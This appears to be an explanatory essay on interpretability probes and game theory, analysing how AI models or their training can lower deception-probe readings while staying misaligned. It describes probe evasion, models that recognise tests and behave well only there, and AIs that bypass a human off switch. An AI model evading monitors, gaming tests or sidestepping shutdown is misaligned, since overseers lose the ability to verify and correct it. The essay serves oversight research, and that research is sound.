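# Strategic evasion of interpretability probes: verification signals that the inspected AI can manipulate

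## What does a probe measure, and how can the inspected model change the reading?

An interpretability probe is a small classifier that reads an AI model's internal activity and outputs a score for some property, such as deception. AI safety researchers study probes because a model's words are weak evidence about its aims. A model with a hidden goal can deny having it in the same words as a model without one. If the two models differ internally, an overseer (the developer, auditor or regulator who has to judge the model) could use a probe to look for the difference.

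Probes are one kind of verification signal, a measurement an overseer uses to judge whether an AI system is aligned, meaning roughly that it pursues the aims its developers intended. The inspected model produces the activity that the probe reads, and training shapes that activity, so either the model or its training can change the reading without changing whether the model is aligned. Economists and game theorists study this problem in other settings, where employers, insurers and inspectors judge people by signals that those people partly control.

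### From activations to a score

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) uses Google's Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 62 layers and 5,376 activations per token at each layer. A person can rarely interpret a single activation, but a property of the text, or of what the model is doing with it, often corresponds to a pattern across many activations, which a classifier can learn from examples.

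The simplest such classifier is the linear probe. It takes the activations h at one layer and one token, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results to a constant b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

s = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far the activations lie along it. To train the probe, researchers collect examples, label each one y = 1 if it has the property and y = 0 if not, and adjust w and b to minimise the logistic loss, −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)], which grows large as s approaches the wrong label. Training the probe does not change the inspected model.

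Kumar's experiment illustrates the procedure and a problem with it. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions under a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that asked for honest answers, and again under one that asked for deliberately false answers. Kumar recorded the activations at the last token of each answer and fitted a probe at every layer. The best probes separated the two sets almost perfectly. But in 29–41% of the cases under the deceptive prompt, the model had answered correctly anyway, and the probes picked those out just as well as the real lies. So the probes detected the state a model is in under a deceptive prompt. That state might be something like an intent to deceive, as Kumar points out, or it might just be recognition of the prompt.

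A probe measures whatever distinguishes its two sets of training examples, so calling it a "deception probe" is a claim that the sets differ in deception. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that high accuracy shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, not that the model uses it. They accept probes for early detection and triage, but list judging a model's alignment or safety from probe results as an inappropriate use. This matters for manipulation because, if the computation that produces a lie does not run through the direction the probe reads, moving the activations along that direction can change the reading without stopping the lie.

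Better training labels improve probes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. In their training data, a fact from earlier in the conversation, such as a tool's output, usually establishes what the model believes. They then tested the probes on model organisms, in this case models deliberately trained to have a hidden goal. Two of these models denied having the same goal, but only one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure. The best probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

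This is close to what an overseer wants to know, which is whether the model is aligned or misaligned. Game theorists call a private fact like this about a player its *type*. However, the probe in that test was a small neural network that read many layers and tokens at once, which is much more elaborate than a linear probe. The researchers had also put the goals in the model themselves, so the result is only indirect evidence about goals that might arise unplanned in ordinary training.

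### Thresholds and error rates

The overseer picks a threshold, and the probe flags cases that score above it and passes those below. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases it flags, the miss rate is the share of bad cases it passes, and the false positive rate is the share of good cases it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also raises more false alarms.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, set their probe's threshold to give a false positive rate of 5% on a validation set. An overseer who does this chooses the false positive rate using examples already known to be good. The true positive rate then depends on the bad cases, which the inspected model can change.

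To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold and report the area under the curve, or AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so a probe that does no better than chance gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

An overseer has to choose a threshold, however, and a probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at that threshold. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and labelled the runs in which the agent's report misled the user. They replayed the finished transcripts through a second model with public weights and probed that model's activations. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but with the threshold set for a 1% false positive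 rate, it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs. It caught 21 at a 2% rate and all 37 at 5%.

Even the last figure somewhat overstates the probe's performance, because Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms per turn but detections per run. If errors on different turns were independent, a 5% rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in more than half of honest runs of 16 turns, the average length in their study. Errors within a run probably cluster, which would lower that share, but anyone who quotes an error rate still needs to say whether it is per turn or per run.

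### Three sources of a changed reading

Suppose a probe works well when its makers first test it, and after further training the same model scores lower on it. The model may have improved, or it may have changed in a way that counts as evasion. Evasion is any change, intended or not, that lowers a detector's score while the bad behaviour or aim remains. A detector is any tool that flags bad behaviour, including probes and models that judge text. Evasion can happen in three different ways.

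The least mysterious way a model can come to change the reading is through selection by training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. If the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the probe fires, training favours any weights that keep the probe's score low. Those weights may remove the bad behaviour, or they may keep it and shift the activations out of the probe's direction. The model doesn't need to represent the probe or intend to evade it. Wong and colleagues observed shifts of this sort in a small model under ordinary reward penalties. Even if the probe isn't part of the reward, a developer who trains twenty candidates, discards those that fail the probe and releases one of the rest is also selecting for low scores.

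A reading can also change because the model *behaves* differently, producing outputs on which the probe was never accurate, while its internal encoding stays the same. A change of writing style was enough to defeat some of Kumar's probes. Wong and colleagues call it semantic evasion when training steers a model into such a blind spot, and representation evasion when the internal encoding changes. To tell the two apart, they run the trained model's text back through the original model. If the probe misses the bad behaviour there too, the text is the cause. If the score is low only on the trained model's own activations, the encoding has shifted. Both can occur in one training run, so an overseer should not expect to find a single cause.

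Finally, the model might deliberately alter its internal state. Barez and colleagues warn that sufficiently capable models may learn to encode information in ways that resist inspection, though they present this as a possibility rather than a finding. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can deliberately alter their internal states at all. They showed Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models a series of sentences, each with a label recording where the model's own activations fell along a chosen direction, then asked the model to imitate one of the labels.

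The activations moved as requested. The effect was strongest along a direction that the researchers had found by using logistic regression to separate moral from immoral content, which is how one builds a linear probe. It was much weaker along directions that account for little of the variation in the activations, and Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a limited subset of what goes on inside them. In one version of the task the model wrote a new sentence each time, so part of the shift may simply reflect different word choices. A second version controls for this by fixing the sentence in advance.

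The experimenters gave the models labels, as many as 256 in some prompts, and asked them to shift their activations. A model facing a real probe would normally get neither the labels nor the request. The result is evidence that models released in 2024 can shift their activations when instructed, but it leaves open whether any model would do so unasked. Ji-An and colleagues also say that they don't use words such as "metacognition" in a human-like sense. "Deliberately" can have a similarly limited meaning here, which is that the model represents the monitoring in some form and shifts its activations because that serves a goal.

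### Why one game can describe all three

For an overseer who sees only the verdict, the evidence a pass provides depends on how often misaligned models pass and how often aligned models pass. If the first rate rises and the second stays the same, a pass becomes weaker evidence of alignment, by the same amount whatever caused the rise. A game theorist can therefore treat the inspected side as a player that gives something up to distort the signal, and work out what the overseer should conclude from a pass. The player may be the model alone or the model together with the training process that shapes it, a combination that resembles a player in that it drifts towards whatever earns reward. Biologists analyze mimicry the same way in harmless flies with wasp-like stripes, although the stripes came from natural selection and not from any fly's plan.

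The description does not imply that the model has intentions, knows about the probe or understands that it is in a game. Experimenters take a similar approach. Zhang and colleagues, for example, set aside an agent's subjective intent and labelled deception by comparing its report with the record of what it had seen and done.

What the overseer should do next still depends on the cause of the low scores. If a reward penalty produced them, taking the probe out of the reward removes that pressure. This would not stop a model that alters its activations to serve its own goals, and such a model might defeat even a probe that played no part in its training. A game captures this difference only if its author builds it into the players' moves and payoffs. Game theorists also usually solve for an equilibrium, in which every player has already found its best move, but a training run may stop well short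 of that.

### A running example

Suppose 10% of a pool of candidate models are misaligned, and a probe with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% gives each model a single verdict. To make the stakes easy to follow, this example uses invented numbers and one verdict per model, whereas real probes score replies or runs.

Out of 1,000 models, 100 are misaligned and 900 are aligned. The probe flags 90 of the misaligned models and 45 of the aligned ones, so 90 of the 135 alarms are correct, and an alarm raises the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 67%. The other 865 models pass. Ten of them are misaligned, so a pass lowers the chance to about 1.2%. Bayes' rule gives the general formula. With p for the share of misaligned models, t for the true positive rate and f for the false positive rate,

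P(misaligned | pass) = p(1 − t) / [p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

and the formula for an alarm has t and f in place of 1 − t and 1 − f.

Doctors interpret test results in the same way, often using odds instead of probabilities. *Likelihood ratios of quantitative laboratory results in medical diagnosis* gives the rule that the odds after a test equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio of the result. For an alarm, that ratio is t/f = 18, which changes the odds that the model is misaligned from 1:9 to 2:1. The starting odds matter as much as the probe does. If only 1% of the models were misaligned, the chance of misalignment after the same alarm would be about 15%.

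Now let evasion lower the true positive rate while the false positive rate stays at 5%.

| True positive rate | Misaligned models among those that pass | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Chance of misalignment after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 of 865 | 1.2% | 67% |
| 30% | 70 of 925 | 7.6% | 40% |
| 5% | 95 of 950 | 10% | 10% |

At a 30% detection rate, an alarm is still useful, but a pass has lost most of its value because it lowers the overseer's estimate of the risk only from 10% to 7.6%. An overseer who has not noticed the change will still take a pass to mean a 1.2% risk, when the actual risk is more than six times as high.

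When the probe flags 5% of misaligned models and 5% of aligned ones, both likelihood ratios equal 1, so the chance of misalignment stays at 10% whatever the verdict. The probe still flags 50 models per thousand, but the overseer would learn just as much by choosing 50 at random.

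## How does a manipulable reading change the decision to deploy or shut down?

An overseer usually reads a probe to decide whether to deploy a model or shut down one that is already running. How much the reading helps her depends on how the model, or the training that shapes it, responds to her use of the probe. Game theorists have studied the shutdown decision for about a decade, mostly assuming that the AI wants whatever the human wants, and private information causes problems even under that assumption.

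### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot considering an action and a human who can switch it off. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or wait and let her decide whether to allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot tries to maximise the human's payoff, U. She knows whether the action would help or harm her, but the robot does not.

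If the robot acts at once, the average payoff is E[U], where U is the payoff of the action. If it switches itself off, the payoff is 0. If it waits for a human to decide, a rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so the average payoff is E[max(U, 0)], which is never lower than the other two. Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of a payoff of 10 and a 40% chance of a payoff of -10. Acting at once has an average payoff of 2, but waiting has an average payoff of 6, because the human stops the action when it would be harmful. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue for building agents that are uncertain about their objectives.

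Wängberg and colleagues restated the problem in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) as a game of incomplete information. In such a game, an imaginary player called Nature first draws the unknown fact at random, in this case the value of the action, and only some players see the result. The same method works for any private fact, including whether a model is aligned.

### When the AI knows things the human doesn't

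The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything that matters, which is a strange assumption about powerful AI systems. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In this version, Nature draws a state of the world, and the human and the AI each receive a private observation of it. The AI then acts, waits or switches itself off, and if it waits, the human decides. Both get the same payoff, so neither has a reason to work against the other. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of strategies with the highest average payoff.

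In their main example, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has obtained code that works on just one version. The code is equally likely to be legacy code (for 1.0) or modern code (for 2.0), and only the AI knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it pays 0:

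| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for the human's approval, she faces an even chance of +3 or −5 on version 1.0, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, so she allows the AI to run the code. The average payoff is 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the human can infer from a request that the code is modern. She then refuses on 1.0 and allows on 2.0, which raises the average payoff to 7/4. No other pair of strategies has as high an average.

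The AI bypasses the off switch half the time, and it does so in the human's interest. It has information it cannot pass on, and by acting alone in some cases it makes its requests in the others more informative.

If the AI's observations add nothing to the human's, the AI can always wait without loss. But a change that brings them closer to this condition can make the AI defer less, as Garber and colleagues showed with examples. In one, the AI always waits when the human sees only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the full number, the best strategy has the AI run one of the two types of code without asking her.

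Communication can have the same effect. An AI that can report everything it sees can leave every decision to the human, but a channel that carries only part of that information may make it defer less. The example below is adapted from Garber and colleagues, with one payoff changed. The AI sees X, Y or Z, and the human sees one of four equally likely situations. Each entry is the payoff from acting multiplied by the probability of the AI's observation. The average payoff is the sum of the entries where the action goes ahead, divided by four.

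| Human sees | AI sees X | AI sees Y | AI sees Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| Situation 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| Situation 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| Situation 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

If the AI cannot send a message, it does best by always waiting. The human cannot tell which column she is in, so she allows the action only in situation 4, for a total of 30. If the AI acted without her approval on Z and waited otherwise, the total would be 29.5.

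With two messages, the AI can use one for X and the other for Y, and the human can then allow the action exactly where it is beneficial, which adds 15 from each column. No message is left for Z. The total is 39 if the AI also waits on Z and reuses the message for Y, but 39.5 if it acts on Z without asking, so it stops deferring on Z. Z can be arbitrarily common, so an AI that used to wait every time may now hardly ever wait. A third message would make it always wait again.

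The entry changed to 1.5 above is 1 in the original example, where the two strategies tie at 39. Garber and colleagues' proof does not consider strategies that reuse a message, so their numbers do not quite establish the result, but the example with 1.5 does.

These strategies give the human the highest possible payoff in the model, but Garber and colleagues argue that this payoff may not capture everything she cares about. They add that the incentives to avoid shutdown are worth understanding whether or not shutdown would be a good thing. They leave open whether such examples are common in practice. Their model also has only a single round and assumes that the human is rational and that the act of consulting her carries no penalty for the AI.

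Another of their results concerns a human who ignores what she could infer from the fact that the AI waited, and relies only on her own observation. Better observations can then lower the payoff she shares with the AI, so an AI that could choose what she sees might prefer to show her less. So even an AI with exactly the human's goals could have a reason to make an overseer's probe readings less informative.

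### The human as the sender

Economists usually analyze messages between parties with different information as a signalling game. A random draw sets the sender's type, which only the sender sees. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver sees it and acts. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each type of sender chooses its best message given how the receiver responds, and the receiver chooses her best action given her beliefs. Those beliefs must follow from Bayes' rule for every message that some type sends.

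*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) makes the human the sender. Her type consists of her preferences and the random errors she makes in choosing, and her message is a set of choices between options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her preferences from these choices, then carries out a new proposal, does nothing, or defers to her.

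If the human never errs and the robot is uncertain about her preferences, deferring is always optimal, as in the original game. If she sometimes errs and the robot is certain, deferring is never optimal, since she could only make the decision worse. If she sometimes errs and the robot is uncertain, whether deferring is optimal depends on how much she errs and how uncertain the robot is. In 1,000 simulated cases, a robot that used only a single best estimate of her preferences never deferred. Benavoli and colleagues treat not deferring as disabling the off switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the robot separate actions for blocking its own shutdown and for causing it.

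The human in this game has almost no reason to lie, because the robot is trying to give her what she wants and misinforming it would usually hurt her. A probe reverses the roles, since the AI's activations carry the message and the human receives it. She can't rely on shared goals to keep the message honest, because she is trying to find out whether the AI shares her goals.

### Adding doubt about the AI's goals

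A deployment decision therefore involves a second uncertainty, about whether the AI shares the human's goals at all. The off-switch models above leave this out, and adding it goes beyond the results proved in those papers. Other researchers have begun to model it separately.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a designer who decides how much patient data to give an AI that may be aligned or may want to do harm. Suppose 40% of patients need a risky treatment, and the AI receives one extra attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. An aligned AI might use it to identify exactly the patients who need treatment. A misaligned AI could claim that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This matches the overall figure of 40%, so the designer cannot catch the lie, and in the worst case she treats everyone in the larger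 group when none of them needed it. She has no test for the AI's type, so her only protection is to give it less information.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant with a 50% chance of being misaligned. The company runs 1,000 tests and deploys the assistant if it never writes deliberately insecure code. If a misaligned assistant had a fixed 1% chance of writing such code on each task, a clean record would reduce the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that could recognise the tests would behave well in all of them, so the chance of misalignment would stay at 50%.

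They also work out an intermediate case, where the assistant can't tell tests from real use and cares only about getting insecure code into deployment. Its best plan is to misbehave about once per thousand tasks, which gives it a 37% chance of passing. By Bayes' rule, the chance of misalignment after a clean record is about 27%. The company deploys anyway, because in this model the company's policy is fixed in advance. A company that could reconsider at that point might well refuse to deploy.

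Kovařík and colleagues think the same worry could apply to tests based on interpretability, though they say such tests may be harder to fool than ordinary benchmarks. An analysis of that case has to let the overseer reconsider after each verdict and let the inspected AI respond.

### The running example as a game

This example uses the earlier pool of 1,000 models, of which 100 are misaligned, and the probe that flags 90% of misaligned models and 5% of aligned ones. The overseer's payoffs, invented for illustration, are 1 for deploying an aligned model, −19 for deploying a misaligned one, and 0 for not deploying. For a model that is already running, leaving it on counts as deploying and shutting it down counts as not deploying.

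If q is the chance that a model is misaligned, deploying it is worth

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 19 = 1 − 20q

which is positive only when q is below 5%. The starting risk is 10%, so without a probe she deploys nothing and gets 0. With a probe that nobody is evading, the risk after a pass is 1.2%, so she deploys all 865 models that pass. She gains 855 from the aligned ones and loses 190 on the ten misaligned ones, a total of 665.

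If the true positive rate falls to t, the number of misaligned models that pass is 100(1 − t), while 855 aligned models still pass. Deploying the passes is worthwhile as long as

855 > 19 × 100(1 − t)

which holds when t is above 55%. Below that, she refuses every model whatever the verdict, and the probe no longer affects what she does. A probe with the 30% rate from the earlier table would be useless for this decision, even though its verdicts still carry some information.

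Now suppose that before the probe runs, each misaligned model (or the training that shaped it) either evades it or doesn't. The overseer cannot see which, and aligned models have no such choice. Evasion cuts the probe's true positive rate from 90% to 5%. A misaligned model gains 1 from deployment and loses 0.34 on the same scale if it evades. The loss might be in capability, or in reward given up during training.

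Game theorists sort the possible outcomes by how much the signal reveals. In a separating equilibrium the two types behave differently, so the signal distinguishes them as well as a noisy probe allows. In a pooling equilibrium they behave alike, so the signal reveals nothing. In a mixed equilibrium at least one player randomises, and the signal may be partly informative.

Separation fails here. If no misaligned model evaded, it would be safe to deploy any model that passed, and the overseer would deploy them all. Evasion would then raise a misaligned model's chance of deployment from 10% to 95%. That gain of 0.85 is more than the 0.34 that evasion subtracts from the model's payoff, so misaligned models would start to evade.

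Pooling, in which every misaligned model evades the probe, is not an equilibrium either. A pass would leave the risk at 10%, so the overseer would deploy nothing. Misaligned models would then lose 0.34 by evading and gain nothing, so they would stop, and deploying a model that passes would be safe again.

*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) describes the same problem for an employer with a new hire on probation. The employer learns from a test only if bad workers don't imitate good ones, but a sufficiently informative test makes imitation worth the effort. So the employer keeps her tests weak enough that imitation isn't worth it. The overseer here has only one probe, of fixed strength, so she has to discourage imitation by adjusting how often she deploys.

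That leaves a mixed equilibrium, in which each side is indifferent between its options. (If either side strictly preferred one option, it would not randomise.) Let e be the share of misaligned models that evade. The share that pass is 10% among those that don't evade and 95% among those that do, which averages to 0.10 + 0.85e. The overseer is indifferent after a pass when the risk is exactly 5%, which requires 45% of misaligned models to pass:

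0.10 + 0.85e = 0.45, so e ≈ 0.41

Let d be the share of passes that she deploys. A misaligned model that doesn't evade reaches deployment with probability 0.10d. One that evades reaches it with probability 0.95d and pays 0.34. These are equal when

0.95d − 0.34 = 0.10d, so d = 0.40

About 41% of misaligned models therefore evade, and she deploys 40% of the models that pass. She never deploys after an alarm, when the risk is 55%. The 41% can be the share of misaligned models in which training happened to produce evasion, so no individual model has to choose at random whether to evade.

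| Per 1,000 models | Misaligned models that evade | Passes deployed | Misaligned models deployed | Overseer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | n/a | n/a | 0 | 0 |
| Probe, no evasion | 0% | 100% | 10 | +665 |
| Evasion she doesn't suspect | 100% | 100% | 95 | −950 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 41% | 40% | 18 | 0 |

In the mixed equilibrium, the overseer deploys 342 aligned models and 18 misaligned ones. Each misaligned model loses her 19 times what an aligned one gains, so the gains and losses cancel, and she would do just as well without the probe. Its verdicts are still informative, since an alarm raises the probability of misalignment from 10% to 55% and a pass lowers it from 10% to 5%. But they don't improve her decision, because she would refuse a flagged model even without the alarm, and after a pass she is indifferent between deploying and refusing. The probe would be useful again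 if she had another use for an alarm, such as investigating flagged models to find out what went wrong.

The result depends on her making a new decision after each verdict. She could do better if she could commit to a rule beforehand. In the example, she also probes every model exactly once, so it doesn't cover how often to inspect.

### Making evasion more expensive

In this game, making a probe harder to evade helps the overseer only past a certain point. If evading reduces a misaligned model's payoff by 0.68, twice as much as before, the overseer deploys 80% of the models that pass instead of 40%, but 41% of misaligned models still evade and her total payoff is still 0. The evasion rate stays the same because it depends only on what makes *her* indifferent between deploying and shutting down, and her payoffs for each outcome haven't changed. The extra deployments add 684 aligned models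 and 36 misaligned ones, and the gains and losses cancel as before.

Once the cost of evasion passes 0.85, misaligned models gain nothing by evading, even if the developer deploys every model that passes. They stop evading, and her total jumps from 0 to 665. So a developer who made a probe somewhat more robust could see no benefit, and then a large one from a further small improvement. In practice the change would be more gradual, because the cost of evasion would vary from one model to another.

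*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies a similar approve-or-reject decision, in which an agent who wants approval can secretly falsify what goes into the test. Its main example is a car that lowers its emissions while regulators are testing it. When falsification is costly enough, the best test approves all compliant cases and rejects all others. When falsification costs less, even the best test rejects some compliant cases, much as the overseer here rejects 60% of the aligned models that pass. Higher falsification costs help the test designer even below that threshold, but unlike the overseer here, she designs the test and commits to it in advance.

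A manipulable probe can fail to improve the overseer's average payoff even when the starting risk is low. If only 3% of models are misaligned, she would deploy every model without a probe, for an average payoff of 0.40 per model. The probe could help only by persuading her to refuse the models it flags. If evasion lowers a misaligned model's payoff by 0.34, about 96% of misaligned models evade in equilibrium. She deploys every model that passes and 60% of those flagged, and her average payoff is still 0.40.

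## When does manipulation mislead an overseer who expects it?

An overseer who knows that models manipulate a probe can correct for it when she reads the score. In one well-known economic model, this correction works perfectly, so manipulation takes effort but misleads no one. That result depends on assumptions that fit workers and employers better than they fit AI systems and their overseers.

### Effort that fools nobody

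Bengt Holmström set out the model in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), a study of what economists call career concerns. A worker wants his employer to think he is talented, because his future pay depends on her opinion. She sees neither his talent nor his effort, only a measure of his performance. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, solves a two-period version in which the measure is

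X = θ + a + ε

where θ is the worker's talent (his type), a is his hidden effort and ε is noise. Talent and noise follow normal distributions with variances σ_θ² and σ_ε². Effort costs the worker a²/2, and in the second period he receives the employer's estimate of his talent as his pay.

Suppose she expects effort a*. She subtracts it from X, then moves the result part of the way back towards the average talent μ, because an unusual result is partly luck:

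estimate = k(X − a*) + (1 − k)μ, where k = σ_θ² / (σ_θ² + σ_ε²)

One more unit of effort raises X by one and her estimate by k, whatever she expected. The worker therefore adds effort until the burden of the next unit reaches k, which happens at a = k. The employer can do the same calculation, so she expects a* = k. With equal variances, k is 0.5, so effort is also 0.5. If average talent is 0 and she sees a performance of 1.5, she subtracts the expected effort of 0.5, halves the remaining 1.0 and estimates his talent at 0.5. She would have reached the same estimate if effort were impossible and his performance had been 1.0.

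The worker has lost 0.125 through his effort and gained nothing, but stopping would leave him worse off. If he made no effort while she still subtracted 0.5, her estimate would fall by 0.25 on average, twice what he would save. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, fixed some errors in Holmström's mathematics and found that the results stayed qualitatively the same.

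The worker's effort is an example of signal jamming, a hidden action that takes effort or money and shifts a signal others use to infer one's type. Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*, used the term in a slightly different setting. The owners of a new firm don't know how profitable it will be, so they look at current profits to decide whether to stay in the market. An established rival preys on the firm to interfere with that inference. The owners know all about the rival but have trouble learning their own firm's prospects.

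The worker puts more effort into manipulating a measure when it is less noisy, because manipulation is then more worthwhile. Suppose talent and the noise in each reading both have variance 1, and the employer averages ten readings, all containing the same effort, instead of using one. Effort rises from 0.5 to 0.91 and its cost from 0.125 to 0.41. But the variance of the employer's remaining uncertainty about the worker's talent falls from 0.5 to 0.09, so she still benefits from better measurement in this example.

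The correction works because everyone shifts the signal by the same amount. In Holmström's model the worker doesn't know his own talent, but he would choose the same effort if he did, because an extra unit of effort raises the estimate of his talent by the same amount whether he is talented or not. Likewise, if every AI model, aligned or misaligned, lowered its probe score by the same predictable amount, the overseer could lower her threshold by that amount and lose no accuracy.

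### When only misaligned models shift their scores

The scores of aligned and misaligned models are unlikely to shift equally, because an aligned model has little to hide from a deception probe. Part of the shift might still be common to both. For example, a training penalty on the probe's score also discourages false alarms, so it could slightly lower aligned models' scores. The overseer can correct for the common part, but any further shift that only misaligned models make can mislead the overseer.

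Suppose aligned models score 0 on average and misaligned ones score 3, with normal noise of variance 1 around each average. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of aligned models and about 91% of misaligned ones. Now suppose manipulation lowers scores by 2.

| | Threshold | Misaligned models flagged | Aligned models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 1.645 | 91% | 5% |
| Every model shifts, overseer adjusts | −0.355 | 91% | 5% |
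| Only misaligned models shift, overseer doesn't adjust | 1.645 | 26% | 5% |
| Only misaligned models shift, overseer adjusts | −0.355 | 91% | 64% |

In the last two rows, the averages are one unit apart instead of three. The overseer can move the threshold to choose which kind of error to make, but no threshold restores the lost distance, even if the overseer knows the exact size of the shift.

Manipulation misleads an overseer, in the ordinary sense, only if she doesn't expect it and so trusts a pass as much as before. If she expects it, her beliefs are still accurate, but they are based on a much poorer signal.

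How much the overseer loses from the poorer signal depends on the decision she is making. With the payoffs from the earlier deployment example (1 for deploying an aligned model, −19 for a misaligned one), the best threshold before the shift yields about 729 per thousand models, and the best threshold after it yields about 160. Even the second figure assumes that the shift stays at 2 whatever threshold she picks.

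### When models differ in their ability to manipulate

Misaligned models may also differ in how much they shift their scores. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes people by their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and their gaming ability, which determines how easily they can push the action higher. An observer who sees only the final action can't separate the two. For example, a student with a high test score may know the subject well or be good at preparing for tests.

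Their central result is that higher stakes make the action more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action. The simpler version that Frankel and Kartik (2020), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use shows why. Take a score x for which higher means more aligned. Let η be the score a model would get without manipulation and γ its gaming ability. Then

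x = η + sγ

where s is the strength of the incentive, which combines how manipulable the data are with how strongly the decision responds to them. If γ were the same for every model, the overseer would subtract sγ and recover η exactly, as Holmström's employer removes the effort. When γ varies, she can subtract only its average effect. The rest stays in the score, and it grows with s.

The table below gives the share of the variation in η that a linear prediction from x explains, when η and γ both have variance 1. The last column covers the more worrying case in which less aligned models tend to be better at gaming.

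| Incentive s | η and γ uncorrelated | Correlation of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 4%, reversed |

These figures include no measurement noise, so a more precise probe wouldn't improve them. In the bottom right cell, the covariance between x and η has changed sign, so a better score is weak evidence of *worse* alignment. Frankel and Kartik allow for this reversal, which needs both a negative correlation and a strong incentive.

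Gaming ability can reflect an agent's skill, how much it gains from a better result, or how willing it is to cheat. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) gives the everyday example of a consumer who spreads her spending over several credit cards, which lowers the share of each credit limit she uses but leaves her just as likely to default.

Frankel and Kartik also point out that showing an action to more observers can make it less informative to the existing ones. A developer might at first use a probe score only for research, then later use it to decide whether to release a model, to satisfy a regulator and to reassure customers. Each new use gives the AI more incentive to lower the score, even if the people who rely on it don't know about one another.

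Some evidence from real exams suggests that the mixture needn't be harmful. *Stakes and Signals* uses a natural experiment in Brazil to compare similar students who took the same test either as a low-stakes school accountability exam or for admission to the country's top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students was wider when the stakes were high, which fits the idea that wealthier students prepared for the test. But the high-stakes scores were also more informative about how students later did at college.

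One possible explanation is that whatever helps a student prepare for an exam also helps at college, so the university has reason to care about both characteristics. Frankel and Kartik note that their argument reverses if the observer wants to learn gaming ability itself. An overseer has no similar reason to treat a model's skill at changing its probe score as evidence of alignment. The Brazilian result is a good reason to check how an observer's goals relate to gaming ability before assuming that higher stakes ruin a measure, but it provides little reassurance that deception probes would remain informative as stakes rise.

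### Repeated readings and the option to stop

An overseer of a deployed model can take readings over time and shut the model down when she becomes suspicious enough. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of problem, with a venture capitalist and a startup as its main example.

The startup is either worth investing in or not, and only its founders know which. The investor receives a continuous stream of noisy performance reports. A good startup's performance grows at a fixed average rate, but a bad one's doesn't unless the founders pay to inflate it. They choose an intensity a between 0 and 1, and at 1 their reports look exactly like those of a good startup. The investor can pull out only at random moments. She gains by leaving a bad startup and loses by leaving a good one, and the reports matter to her only as evidence. The founders want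 to keep the funding for as long as possible.

In Ekmekci and colleagues' equilibrium, the investor pulls out at the first opportunity once p, the probability that the startup is bad, passes a cutoff. Founders who care little about the future never inflate their reports, but more patient founders do when their reputation is neither very good nor very bad. In one numerical example, they start when p reaches about 20%, inflate most at the investor's cutoff of about 57%, and stop at about 63%. Below that range, the funding is safe enough without manipulation, and above it, the startup probably can't be saved.

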